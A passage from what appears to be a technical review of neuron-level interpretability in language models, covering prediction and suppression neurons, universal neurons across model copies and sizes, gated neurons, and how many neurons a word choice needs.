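The shape of the distribution of a neuron's scores is enough to detect these types automatically. Let z be a token's score minus the average score, divided by the standard deviation. Skew is the average of z³ over all tokens, and kurtosis is the average of z⁴. Raising z to the fourth power gives a few extreme scores great weight, so a high kurtosis means that a few tokens stand out. The third power keeps the sign, so skew shows whether they stand out above or below the rest. Four invented neurons illustrate this:

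| Scores | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve around 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | None |
| The same, but 1 token in 1,000 scores +20 | 1.4 | +4.8 | 83 | Prediction |
| The same, but 1 token in 1,000 scores −20 | 1.4 | −4.8 | 83 | Suppression |
| Half the tokens around +3, half around −3 | 10 | 0 | 1.4 | Partition |

Partition neurons have ordinary kurtosis but high variance. A neuron like 892, with only four outlying tokens, would have a kurtosis of about 15 if each scored +20, still well above the bell curve's 3.

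In all five copies of GPT-2 Medium, prediction neurons become increasingly common from about halfway through the model. At the very end, the number of suppression neurons rises sharply. Gurnee and colleagues found largely the same pattern in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Pythia has separate matrices for reading and scoring tokens, so the pattern doesn't depend on GPT-2's use of one matrix for both.

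This result is more stable partly because it requires less similarity between models. A kurtosis of 83 shows that a neuron singles out some tokens, but not which ones. Two models could have the same number of prediction neurons at the same depth without both having a neuron for " an".

Two copies can also perform the same role with different numbers of neurons, because training rewards a model for giving " an" the right probability, which depends on the total of all contributions to the logits. Suppose a neuron in copy A fires equally strongly at 1,000 of a million positions. In copy B, one neuron fires at 500 of these positions and another at the remaining 500. Together they have the same effect, but each has a correlation of only 0.71 with the neuron in copy A. If the best mixture reaches 0.25, the excess is 0.46, and the neuron in copy A doesn't count as universal. If four neurons in copy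 B split the positions equally, each correlation would be 0.5. If the neurons in copy B instead all fired at all 1,000 positions and each added a smaller amount, every correlation would be 1, because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

Gurnee and colleagues found several prediction and suppression neurons for the same set of tokens within one model. The suppression neurons fired far more often when the next token belonged to the set they suppress. They suggest that these neurons fire when such a token is plausible but not certain, and that many imperfect neurons together produce a better-calibrated estimate. If " an" works this way in some models, a search for a single counterpart to neuron 892 could miss most of the relevant neurons.

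### When universal neurons form

In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) followed five copies of GPT-2 Small through training. After 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 steps (a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through), they measured excess correlation on 5 million tokens. Unlike Gurnee and colleagues, they compared the reference copy with each other copy separately, so a neuron needed to match well in only one other copy to count as universal for that pair.

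On average, 4.74 per cent of neurons were universal at the first checkpoint, 5.56 per cent at the second and 5.71 per cent at the third, so most of the growth happened before the first measurement. The percentage depends heavily on the cut-off. At the last checkpoint, it is 11.33 per cent with a cut-off of 0.4 and 2.41 per cent with a cut-off of 0.6.

More than 80 per cent of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. In the last two layers, the figure was consistently above 90 per cent, while layers 3 to 5 were less stable. Nandan and colleagues checked only whether a neuron remained universal, so a neuron and its counterpart could both have changed what they fire on.

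They also removed neurons by setting their activations to zero. Removing the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially and raised its loss, by far the most in the first layer. Removing the non-universal neurons had little effect. But the paper describes this control as removing all the non-universal neurons, which would be nearly 35,000 of the model's 36,864. It is hard to believe that GPT-2 Small works almost normally without them, so the comparison needs repeating with groups of equal size.

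### Matching across sizes and families

Comparing models from different families is harder because they split text into different tokens. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) solved this by keeping only the token boundaries that two models share. If one model treats " umbrella" as a single token and another splits it into " umb" and "rella", the method averages the second model's activations over its two tokens and compares the result with the first model's activation.

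They then looked for pairs of neurons in which each is the other's best match, which they call Rosetta Neurons. Miller and Neo's second search matched neurons with tokens in much the same way. The models came from four families (GPT-2, Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5) and had roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters. Each comparison used two models of similar size.

The number of matches grew with size, but more slowly than the number of neurons. It followed a power law,

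number of matches = c × (number of neurons)^α

with α between about 0.5 and 0.7. At α = 0.6, doubling the number of neurons increases the matches by about 52 per cent. The clearest data come from pairs of Pythia models that differ only in their random start:

| Pythia model | Neurons | Matched neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3,072 | 517 | 16.8% |
| 31M | 6,144 | 778 | 12.7% |
| 70M | 12,288 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
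| 160M | 36,864 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| 410M | 98,304 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

These shares are higher than those of Gurnee and colleagues because the criterion is more lenient, since two neurons can be each other's best match even if their correlation is low. For Pythia-160M, the share is 8.6 per cent by this criterion and 1.26 per cent by excess correlation. However, chance accounts for few of the matches. Untrained copies of the 160M model had 97 matches, and shuffling the text positions of one model in a pair of trained models left about 20 to 100.

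The Pythia pairs also cover the early part of training, which Nandan and colleagues didn't measure. The 160M pair had 5,192 matches after 1,000 steps, 2,905 after 10,000 and 3,186 after 25,000, and the number hardly changed from then to step 143,000. So in these models, the number of shared neurons settles in roughly the first sixth of training.

Dravid and colleagues attribute the power law to competition for neurons. They assume that a model has more patterns to represent than neurons, and that importance falls off steeply from the most important pattern to the least. On this account, a pattern gets its own neuron only if it is important enough. A larger model can give more patterns their own neurons, but each additional pattern is less important, so the number of these neurons grows more slowly than the model. If this is right, a common word such as " an" should be among the first to get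 its own neuron. The explanation fits the data, but the researchers didn't measure the importance of the patterns independently, and other mechanisms could also produce a power law.

If the account is right, the shared neurons should also become more selective as models grow. In the Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5 families, the average kurtosis of the shared neurons' token scores rose with model size, while the average for other neurons stayed close to the value for a normal distribution. A few neurons with extreme values can raise an average, so this doesn't show that most shared neurons in large models promote only a few tokens.

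Dravid and colleagues found that removing the 2,672 neurons that Pythia-160M shared with GPT-2 Small sharply worsened Pythia's predictions. For comparison, they removed five random sets of 2,672 other neurons, spread over the layers in the same proportions, which was a better control than the one in the 2025 study. But Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons tend to have larger weights, so part of the damage could come from the size of the change.

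These studies compare the number of shared neurons at each model size, but they don't trace an individual neuron from a small model to a larger one. Dravid and colleagues used GPT-2 Small, Medium and XL but not Large, so neuron 892 was again not among the candidates. The best evidence that similar neurons exist in other models is still the next-token neurons that Neo and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Medium and Pythia.

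### Gated neurons

Most newer models replace GPT-2's neurons with gated ones. The most common design is SwiGLU, which *Prox* (2026) notes is used in Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral. A SwiGLU neuron has two sets of input weights:

activation = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^−z)

As in GPT-2, the neuron adds its activation times w_out to the residual stream. Swish has nearly the same shape as GELU, with a slightly deeper dip, to about −0.28. But the second factor, which is called the linear input here, can be any positive or negative number. Suppose that each unit of activation adds 0.2 to the logit of " an":

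| Gate input | Linear input | Activation | Change in logit of " an" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 11.8 | +2.4 |
| 4 | −3 | −11.8 | −2.4 |
| −1 | 3 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| −1 | −3 | 0.8 | +0.2 |

The same neuron can therefore strongly promote a word in one context and strongly suppress it in another. A GPT-2 neuron can't do this, because its activation is never strongly negative. Gerstner and Schütze describe an example in OLMo-7B, layer 30 neuron 10972. Its gate opens if the residual stream doesn't yet favour "when". If the stream contains signs of other time-related words, the neuron promotes "when". If it doesn't, the neuron suppresses "when" further.

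A single gated neuron could in principle handle both articles, which takes two neurons in GPT-2. Its output vector would favour " an" over " a", its gate would open where an article should come next, and its linear input would be positive before a vowel sound and negative before a consonant.

The direction of the output vector is also partly arbitrary, because changing the signs of both w_in and w_out cancels out and leaves the neuron's behaviour the same. For example, Gerstner and Schütze describe OLMo's "again" neuron (layer 31, neuron 9634) in two ways, both correct. Its output vector points towards "again" in their 2026 description, but away from "again" in their 2025 paper, where the activations have the opposite signs.

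The skew of the token scores changes sign when the output vector does, so it can't distinguish prediction neurons from suppression neurons in these models. Kurtosis stays the same, so it can still show that a neuron acts mainly on a few tokens. In OLMo-7B, Gerstner and Schütze used a very high kurtosis cut-off and found 1,729 such neurons among 352,256, mostly in the final layers, as in GPT-2. They guessed whether each one promotes or suppresses its tokens from the angle between w_gate and w_in, since similar vectors should usually give inputs of the same sign. They don't consider this guess very trustworthy, and the "again" neuron doesn't fit that assumption. With the signs used in the 2026 description, its two input vectors are similar, but the gate input was positive and the linear input negative for 67.7 per cent of the tokens.

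### Repeating the GPT-2 procedure on a gated model

To search the weights, Miller and Neo ranked neurons by their highest congruence with a token. In a gated model, the ranking should use the absolute value of congruence, because a search for high positive scores would miss neurons like OLMo's "when" neuron. Its output vector points away from "when", and it promotes the word through negative activations.

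The size of the congruence is also less meaningful. The linear input passes through no activation function, so multiplying w_in by a positive constant and dividing w_out by the same constant leaves the neuron's output unchanged, as in a ReLU neuron. To compare gated neurons, one should multiply the congruence by a typical strong activation.

Running the model on ordinary text and listing a neuron's top activations covers only one end of its range. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, look for a neuron's influence at both its positive and negative extremes. For a next-token neuron, it is safer to keep all four sign combinations separate, as Gerstner and Schütze do. A list of extremes would have missed the readable activations of the "again" neuron.

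The sign of a gated neuron's activation is arbitrary, so a correlation of −0.9 between two gated neurons can be as good a match as +0.9. Dravid and colleagues ranked matches by the highest correlation, not the highest absolute value. They define a neuron as having only one set of input weights, and they don't specify which quantity they recorded for Qwen2.5, whose neurons are gated. If they recorded the full activation, they may have missed true counterparts with the opposite sign. If they recorded only the gate's output, two neurons could match even though their linear inputs, and therefore their effects, differ.

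Patching the full activation from one prompt into another works as before. Patching the gate and linear inputs separately can help show which of them distinguishes the prompts, but the results can be misleading. Suppose the gate and linear inputs are 4 and 3 on the apple prompt, and −1 and −3 on the lemon prompt, giving activations of 11.8 and 0.8. Patching only the gate input into the lemon run gives −11.8, and patching only the linear input gives −0.8. Each patch alone pushes the model away from " an", even though patching both inputs together restores the apple value.

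**Ablation.** A gated neuron's average activation can be close to zero even if it is often strongly active, because positive and negative values cancel. Replacing an activation with the average may then amount to switching the neuron off. Unlike in GPT-2, reversing the sign of a gated neuron's activation can give a value that the neuron also takes on real text, but this still isn't a substitute for removing the neuron.

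## Counting how many neurons a word choice needs

In GPT-2 Large, copying one neuron's activation from the apple prompt recovers half of the effect of changing "lemon" to "apple". Comparing this with the number of neurons other word choices need helps show whether it is typical. Published counts range from one to nearly 300,000, mainly because researchers have used different criteria for success. Changing a model's answer takes far fewer neurons than reproducing its full preference for that answer.

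### Two neurons for singular and plural

*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* gives an early count for grammar. Jingcheng Niu and colleagues applied Dai and colleagues' search for knowledge neurons to choices such as "those horses" against "that horses". They used BERT, which receives "horses" as input when it predicts the word before it. Across 1,000 pairs of sentences, they found one neuron in layer 9 that mattered for "these" and "those", and one in layer 10 that mattered for "this" and "that". As in Dai and colleagues' study, the count is small partly because of the search's adjustable cut-off.

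Setting the plural neuron to zero also lowered the probability of other plural words, such as "two" and "several", and raised that of most singular ones, including "a" and "an". Because both articles are singular, this result is not evidence about how GPT-2 chooses between them. Zeroing the neuron also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can go with a singular noun but usually doesn't. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects how often words occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

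Intervening on the neurons rarely changed which word BERT ranked higher. BERT ranked the right word higher in every pair before the intervention and in 94.8 per cent of pairs afterwards. On three similar tests, the share fell by 2.0 to 2.7 percentage points.

The probabilities can still shift a lot. For example, if "those" starts at 99 per cent and "that" at 1 per cent, removing a neuron that supplies 2 logits of the difference changes them to 93 and 7 per cent, making the wrong word seven times as likely.

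The count also depends on which word the model has to choose. When the sentence already contains "that" and the model must choose between "grocery store" and "grocery stores", Niu and colleagues list 14 singular and 16 plural neurons for GPT-2 Small, most of them in the first layer. They couldn't test the choice between "that" and "those" in GPT-2, because the noun that determines the choice comes later. The choice between "a" and "an" has the same problem. Miller and Neo avoided it by naming the tree earlier in the prompt.

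### About 200 neurons for a verb

Arora and colleagues set a stricter test by measuring how many MLP neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs to reproduce its full preference for the right verb. Their prompts were openings such as "The parents", which calls for "are", and "The secretaries near the cars", which calls for "have". For each of four sentence patterns, they scored the neurons on 300 pairs of prompts and tested the highest-scoring ones on 40 other pairs.

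They call such a set of neurons a circuit. To test one, they replaced activations with their averages over a set of prompts. Let m be the logit of the right verb minus that of the wrong one, averaged over the test prompts:

faithfulness = (m with all neurons outside the circuit averaged − m with all neurons averaged) / (m of the full model − m with all neurons averaged)

completeness = (m with only the circuit averaged − m with all neurons averaged) / (m of the full model − m with all neurons averaged)

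A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a lower completeness is better, despite the name. Suppose m is 4 for the full model and 0 with all neurons averaged. If the circuit alone gives an m of 3.8, its faithfulness is 0.95. If averaging only the circuit leaves m at 0.4, its completeness is 0.1. Faithfulness tests whether the circuit is sufficient, and completeness tests whether it is necessary. If a model had two separate circuits that could each supply the full preference, either one would have a faithfulness of 1 but also a completeness of 1, the worst score.

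With about 200 neurons, both scores were nearly perfect. The model has 458,752 MLP neurons. The researchers counted a neuron once for each token position where they kept it, so there may be fewer than 200 distinct neurons. The count also leaves out the attention heads, which have to carry information from the subject to the position before the verb.

A different search might find a set smaller than 200, because Arora and colleagues simply took the neurons with the highest scores. The model also needs fewer than 200 to rank the right verb first, since a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.5 would usually be enough for that.

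### Why neurons gave smaller circuits than layer outputs

Each MLP in Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, but the vector it adds to the residual stream has only 4,096 entries. Earlier studies that compared neurons with learned features had treated those entries as the "neurons". Arora and colleagues found that circuits built from neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from output entries, even though there are more neurons to choose from. The factor was similar in Gemma-2-2B.

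They attribute this to the activation function, which the model applies to each neuron separately. This encourages useful patterns to line up with single neurons, but nothing similar encourages them to line up with single output entries. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 and the output vector (3, 1, −2, −2), so it adds 6, 2, −4 and −4 to the stream. Keeping this contribution takes one unit in a circuit of neurons but four in a circuit of output entries. In Llama, it could take thousands of entries.

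Arora and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, but their scores fit it. The neurons' scores were more spread out and had more extreme values than those of the output entries, so the top few neurons accounted for more of the total.

### One neuron that turns capitals into states

In the same study, Arora and colleagues gave the instruction-tuned version of the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, they found 257 neurons with high scores and picked out 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed meaningful. Four of these seemed to signal that the answer should be a capital city, and neuron 8079 in layer 23 had the highest score of the four.

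They multiplied this neuron's activation by values from 0 to 2 and recorded the probabilities of the capital, the state and the city in the question. On most of the 50 questions, scaling this one neuron could change the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

| | Neuron 892 | Neuron 8079 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 Large | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
| What it favours | The token " an" | Capitals over states |
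| Intervention | Patching from a matched prompt | Multiplying the activation by 0 to 2 |
| Prompts | One pair | 50 questions of the same form |
| Result | Recovers 50% of the logit difference | Can change the top answer on most questions |
| Evidence of when it fires | A test on 10 million tokens | An automatic description |

The 50 questions are much better evidence of a consistent effect than one pair of prompts. They also make general damage an unlikely explanation, since a damaged model should make varied mistakes instead of repeatedly naming the right state. But the questions all have the same form, so they don't show what the neuron does in other contexts. The evidence on ordinary text is better for neuron 892.

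The intervention on neuron 892 was also more natural, because its replacement value came from a real prompt. A comparable test for neuron 8079 would take the replacement value from a question that asks for the state, such as "Which state contains Dallas?"

### The Lion King example

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that most neurons in modern models have one main job. One example is a riddle about *The Lion King*, which Qwen3-32B answers with "Scar", the lion who kills Simba's father. When Goodfire removed 18 "Lion King" neurons, the model answered "Simba". Yavuz gives the probability of "Scar" as 24 per cent after this removal and 91 per cent after removing 18 random neurons from the same layers.

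The result shows that the group of 18 neurons affects the word choice, but it doesn't show that all 18 are needed. The fall in the probability of "Scar" from 91 to 24 per cent is a drop of about 3.5 in log-odds, or 0.19 per neuron if all 18 contribute equally. In that case, removing 12 would bring the probability down to 50 per cent. If the contributions are unequal, removing a few strong neurons might be enough. Yavuz notes that the essay doesn't explain how Goodfire chose the size of the group, how it removed the neurons or what smaller groups do.

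### Testing every subset of 12 neurons

In the second of that paper's two studies, Yavuz examined these questions in three smaller models. Each prompt required two steps of reasoning, as in "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to identify the main character as Simba, then identify the killer of Simba's father as Scar. Yavuz defined the margin as the logit of the final answer ("Scar") minus the logit of the intermediate answer ("Simba").

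For each question, Yavuz proceeded as follows:

1. Run the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" and record the neurons' activations at the last token.
2. Copy these activations into the run on the full question, one neuron at a time, and measure how far each lowers the margin. To save time, do this only for the 300 neurons with the largest estimated effects.
3. Keep the six neurons with the largest measured effects and the next six by estimated effect.
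4. Patch every possible subset of the 12. There are 2¹², or 4,096, including the empty one.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Margin reversed by all 12 neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Margin reversed by 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest subset that reverses it | 1 to 6 neurons | 1 to 8 neurons | 1 to 7 neurons |
| Median smallest subset | 4 | 2 | 2 |
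| Questions with two separate subsets that each reverse it | 3 | 7 | 7 |

On 8 of the 28 questions where the full group worked, a single neuron was enough. On the Lion King question, it took 4 neurons in Qwen, 8 in Llama and 7 in Gemma. The effect grew gradually with the number of neurons. On average, a subset's effect was about 80 per cent of the sum of its neurons' individual effects.

The results carried over to other wordings of the same question. Yavuz ranked the 4,095 non-empty subsets by their effect on the original wording and again on the rephrased one, and the two rankings had a correlation of about 0.98. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the individual effects of 12 neurons largely determine all 4,095 results. If those effects added up, with a standard deviation of half their average, and rephrasing shuffled them at random among the neurons, the correlation would still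 be about 0.8, because larger subsets have larger effects in either wording. A high correlation also doesn't show that the effects stayed the same size.

A group typically lowered the margin on its own question by 1.5 to 1.9 times the margin's original size, but on other questions by only 0.09 to 0.18 times. So these neurons are tied to a subject such as *The Lion King*, whereas neurons 892 and 8079 seem to work across many prompts that call for the same kind of answer.

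Part of the effect comes from disruption alone. When Yavuz took the replacement values from an unrelated two-step question, the margin still fell by 85% to 92%. That is about half of the full effect, and nearly enough to bring "Simba" level with "Scar", even though the replacement values contained no information about Simba. Yavuz therefore doesn't claim that the neurons represent only the intermediate answer.

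### How the margin changes the count

A group of neurons reverses the model's preference when its effect is larger than the margin. The number of neurons needed is therefore partly a measure of how confident the model was. Suppose that 12 neurons each lower the margin by 0.5 logits and that their effects add up:

| Original margin | Neurons needed to reverse it | Separate groups that can each do so |
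|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 12 |
| 1.8 | 4 | 3 |
| 2.8 | 6 | 2 |
| 3.2 | 7 | 1 |
| 6.5 | More than 12 | 0 |

The neurons do the same thing in every row. At a margin of 0.4, one researcher could report that a single neuron controls the answer, and another could report the same of a different neuron. At 3.2, any two groups of neurons that work must share at least two neurons, which could make the shared neurons look indispensable.

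Yavuz's results follow this pattern. Of the 15 questions with a margin below 4 logits where the full group worked, 13 had two separate subsets that each reversed the margin. Only 4 of 13 questions with a margin of 4 or more did. On the four questions where the full group failed, the margin was at least 4.6. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results and calls the finding exploratory. The questions also differed in ways other than their margins.

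When two answers have nearly equal logits, removing one neuron can change the answer even if that neuron is only a small part of the mechanism. Suppose 100 neurons each add 0.1 to the logit difference between " an" and " a", and the rest of the model subtracts 9.95. The logit for " an" is then higher by 0.05. Removing any one of the 100 neurons makes the logit for " a" higher, so each is necessary for the answer " an", although each supplies only 1 per cent of the push towards it.

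A forum post, *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, describes an effect of this size, in which a neuron reliably shifted the margin by only about 0.1 to 0.15 logits. Such a neuron could reverse a choice between two words only if their probabilities were closer than about 54 to 46 per cent. In the same post, changing as few as five neurons in late layers was enough to reverse a model's preference.

The result for neuron 8079 is a count of changed answers, so it depends on the margins of the 50 questions. The 50 per cent recovery for neuron 892 is a share of the gap in logit difference between two prompts, so it doesn't depend on whether the preferred article changes. The published figures show that this gap was too large for half of it to be a tiny effect. GPT-2 Large gave " an" a probability of 64 per cent on the apple prompt, which leaves at most 36 per cent for " a", so the logit difference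 was at least 0.58. On the lemon prompt, the difference was negative, so the gap was larger than 0.58. Neuron 892 therefore contributed more than 0.29 logits, and probably much more, given the jump of about 1.5 logits at layer 31 on the logit lens chart.

### Facts, tasks and whole predictions

Recalling a fact seems to depend on more neurons than choosing a very common word. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons mostly represent something related to the fact. This agrees with Geva and colleagues' early suggestion that single neurons may store ready-made predictions mainly for very common patterns.

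Changing a few neurons can be enough to switch a model to a different task. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) made three models perform tasks such as translating from English to French without any examples in the prompt. Changing between 1 and 64 neurons was usually enough. Their "neurons" are entries in the outputs of attention heads, not MLP neurons, and they used an optimisation procedure to choose which ones to change and by how much. The count therefore shows how few neurons can be changed to start the behaviour, but the model may normally use many more units for it.

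Ernst and colleagues also found that the effects weren't additive. In the translation task, some of the neurons with the largest estimated benefits lowered the logit of the right word, and the best strength for one neuron could depend on the strength of another. Yavuz's nearly additive results may therefore not hold for other kinds of neurons or for larger changes.

The highest counts come from trying to preserve all of a model's predictions at once. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activations that they studied in one Qwen model, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. A follow-up, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), allowed the same rise in loss and measured how many neurons 23 models had to keep for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest,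 while the share of neurons fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent.

These numbers are compatible with the figure of 200 for a verb. The 200 neurons had to preserve the difference between two logits on four sentence patterns, while the larger sets had to preserve the probability of whatever came next in ordinary text. inneratom-ai also kept the neurons with the strongest activations rather than those with the largest effect on the prediction, so the larger sets probably include many neurons that barely affect it.

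### Different circuits for the same task

Even a circuit that passes every test may not be the only one. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), Chen and colleagues describe two circuits for the IOI task that both chose the right name every time but had an overlap of only 4.1 per cent. The overlap is the number of shared parts divided by the number of distinct parts across both circuits, so two circuits of 100 parts each would share about eight.

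Chen and colleagues use the name "Functional Anisotropy Hypothesis" for the usual assumption that a model carries out each function through one nearly unique mechanism. Their result counts against this assumption. They studied a different task, and connections between larger components rather than single neurons, so their result doesn't show that GPT-2 Large has a second, unrelated set of neurons for " an". But it does mean that finding one set that works doesn't rule out others.

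Researchers can also find a convincing mechanism where none exists. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compare the field with an experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Because the standard analysis didn't correct for the large number of comparisons, it found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Similarly, several interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each finding against explicit alternatives.

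Neuron 892 recovers 50 per cent of the logit difference, but the best of 5,120 neurons might often recover a large share, whatever the words. Repeating the search on a hundred other word choices would show how unusual 50 per cent is. The result for " an" would be exceptional if the best neuron typically recovered 5 per cent, but ordinary if it typically recovered 40 per cent. Running the same search on a copy of GPT-2 Large with random weights would show how much the best neuron recovers when the model has learned nothing.

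Testing every subset would then show whether neuron 892 can reverse the choice alone, and whether other neurons can reverse it without 892. With 12 candidates, this takes 4,096 runs for each pair of prompts, fewer than Miller and Neo's search of layer 31. It would make sense to include pairs with both small and large logit differences, since a count from one pair could mostly reflect how close the two articles' logits were.

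## Judging whether single neurons are the right unit to study

Counting neurons is only useful if each one has a fairly definite role. After 2023, many interpretability researchers doubted this and turned to features that a separate model learns from the activations. In late 2026, several groups argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. The dispute matters for neuron 892, which could have other roles besides promoting " an" or be one part of a larger component.

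### Why researchers turned to learned features

Many neurons seem to be polysemantic, meaning they fire on several apparently unrelated kinds of input. In the best-known example, one neuron in InceptionV1, an image model from 2014, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Neurons in language models looked no better. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the search for explanations in GPT-2 XL:

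1. Show GPT-4 some passages with the neuron's activation on each token, and ask for a short explanation.
2. Give GPT-4 only the explanation and have it predict the activations.
3. Score the explanation by how closely the predictions match the real activations.

Cammarata, who started that project, writes that it found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In GPT-2 XL, that would be about 5,200 of 307,200. In the same year, Anthropic researchers rated neurons in a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. But a low score can also result from the limits of the explainer or the tools.

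The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons was superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by storing them as overlapping directions. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a toy model in which two neurons represent five concepts. If the two activations are the coordinates of a point on a plane, the five concepts can be directions towards the corners of a pentagon, 72 degrees apart. A later part of the model can test for a concept by taking the dot product of the activations with that concept's direction.

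If one of the five concepts is present at strength 1, it scores 1, its two neighbours score 0.31 and the other two score −0.81, so a threshold of 0.5 picks out the right one. But if two non-neighbouring concepts are present together, each scores only 0.19, while the absent concept between them scores 0.62. Superposition therefore works only if the concepts rarely occur together. It also makes single neurons hard to read, because a neuron along the first concept's direction is active for three of the five.

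Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, however. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives other possible causes, including concepts whose directions are at right angles to each other but don't line up with individual neurons. For example, if one concept sets two neurons to 1 and 1, and another sets them to 1 and −1, the first neuron fires on both concepts, even though there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

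In either case, the remedy is to look for directions instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that learns such directions, called features. It resembles the transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen used on Qwen-3, but it reconstructs its own input, a vector of the model's activations, instead of predicting an MLP's output. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features at once. There are usually far more features than entries in the vector; Arora and colleagues used autoencoders with eight times as many.

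Some of the evidence against neurons as the unit of study doesn't depend on autoencoders. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) compared neurons in AlexNet, an early image model, with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Explanations based on principal components were more complete and easier for people to understand.

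### Problems with the learned features

An autoencoder's reconstruction is never exact, and the error can be large. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated how much a language model's predictions worsen when one of the best autoencoders of the time is inserted into its residual stream. They usually became as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. This estimate was for an autoencoder at a single layer, and tracing a circuit requires autoencoders at several.

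Arora and colleagues add two further faults. A broad feature can split into several narrow ones, or it can fail to fire where a more specific feature covers the case (absorption). For example, a feature for "a vowel sound comes next" might fire before "orange" and "egg" but not before "apple", because a separate apple feature already includes that information. Someone studying the choice of article would then see the vowel feature miss "apple" without knowing why.

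Different teams also got different features from the same model, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, and many features were vaguer than their labels. A feature labelled "God" might fire on any faintly religious or awe-inspiring text. Méloux and colleagues include sparse autoencoders among the methods that can produce plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks. A list of readable features is therefore not enough to show that the model has learned those concepts.

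### Cammarata's case that networks are already clean

Cammarata helped establish the older view by co-authoring *Zoom In*, the 2020 essay that introduced the superposition example from InceptionV1. The October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that this example and the cat-and-car neuron were misread. It also gives preliminary estimates for the language model Qwen3-32B.

Because Qwen3's neurons are gated, Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". Roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as a single thing.

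Leiphone's *推翻一切！* ("Overturning everything!", 2026), a Chinese article on the essay, describes the new account of the cat-and-car neuron. According to the new account, the neuron detects V shapes, including flames, the spray from a fireboat and the pointed faces of foxes, and its negative pole responds to round shapes. Synthetic images that maximised the neuron's activation had misled researchers, because the training data contained so many cats and dogs that whiskers and fur appeared in the images.

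In the superposition example, a car feature seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons, and later neurons could supposedly recover it from them. Cammarata now says that nothing in the network reads that combination. According to Leiphone, the supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical objects that face the camera, whether dogs or cars.

Leiphone reports that Cammarata also tested what happens when a network runs short of neurons, by cutting one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining from scratch. All ten neurons were readable but broader. For example, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. If networks use superposition when they have too few neurons, the ten should have become mixtures of unrelated things. In another comparison, features from a sparse autoencoder responded several times more broadly than the original neurons.

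The squeezed layer is weaker evidence about language models. Superposition is most useful for concepts that rarely occur together, such as the names of two obscure towns, but curves occur in almost every photograph. A layer that detects simple shapes may therefore benefit little from superposition.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gains new triggers related to its existing ones during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This would explain how the triggers came to share a neuron, but predicting when it fires still requires knowing all of them.

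Almost any two triggers have something in common, so an inventive enough description written after the fact can make most neurons seem to have a single function. A better test is whether the description predicts activations that weren't used to write it.

### Predicting activations from a description

Tigges and colleagues ran such tests in November 2026 on the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons activate it and which later ones use its output, then grouped the resulting small circuits into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or had one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. An exception in the appendix is a Colorado neuron with a rare mode for tornadoes.

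AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- A judge model predicted from the description whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was 95 per cent accurate when the alternative was random text.
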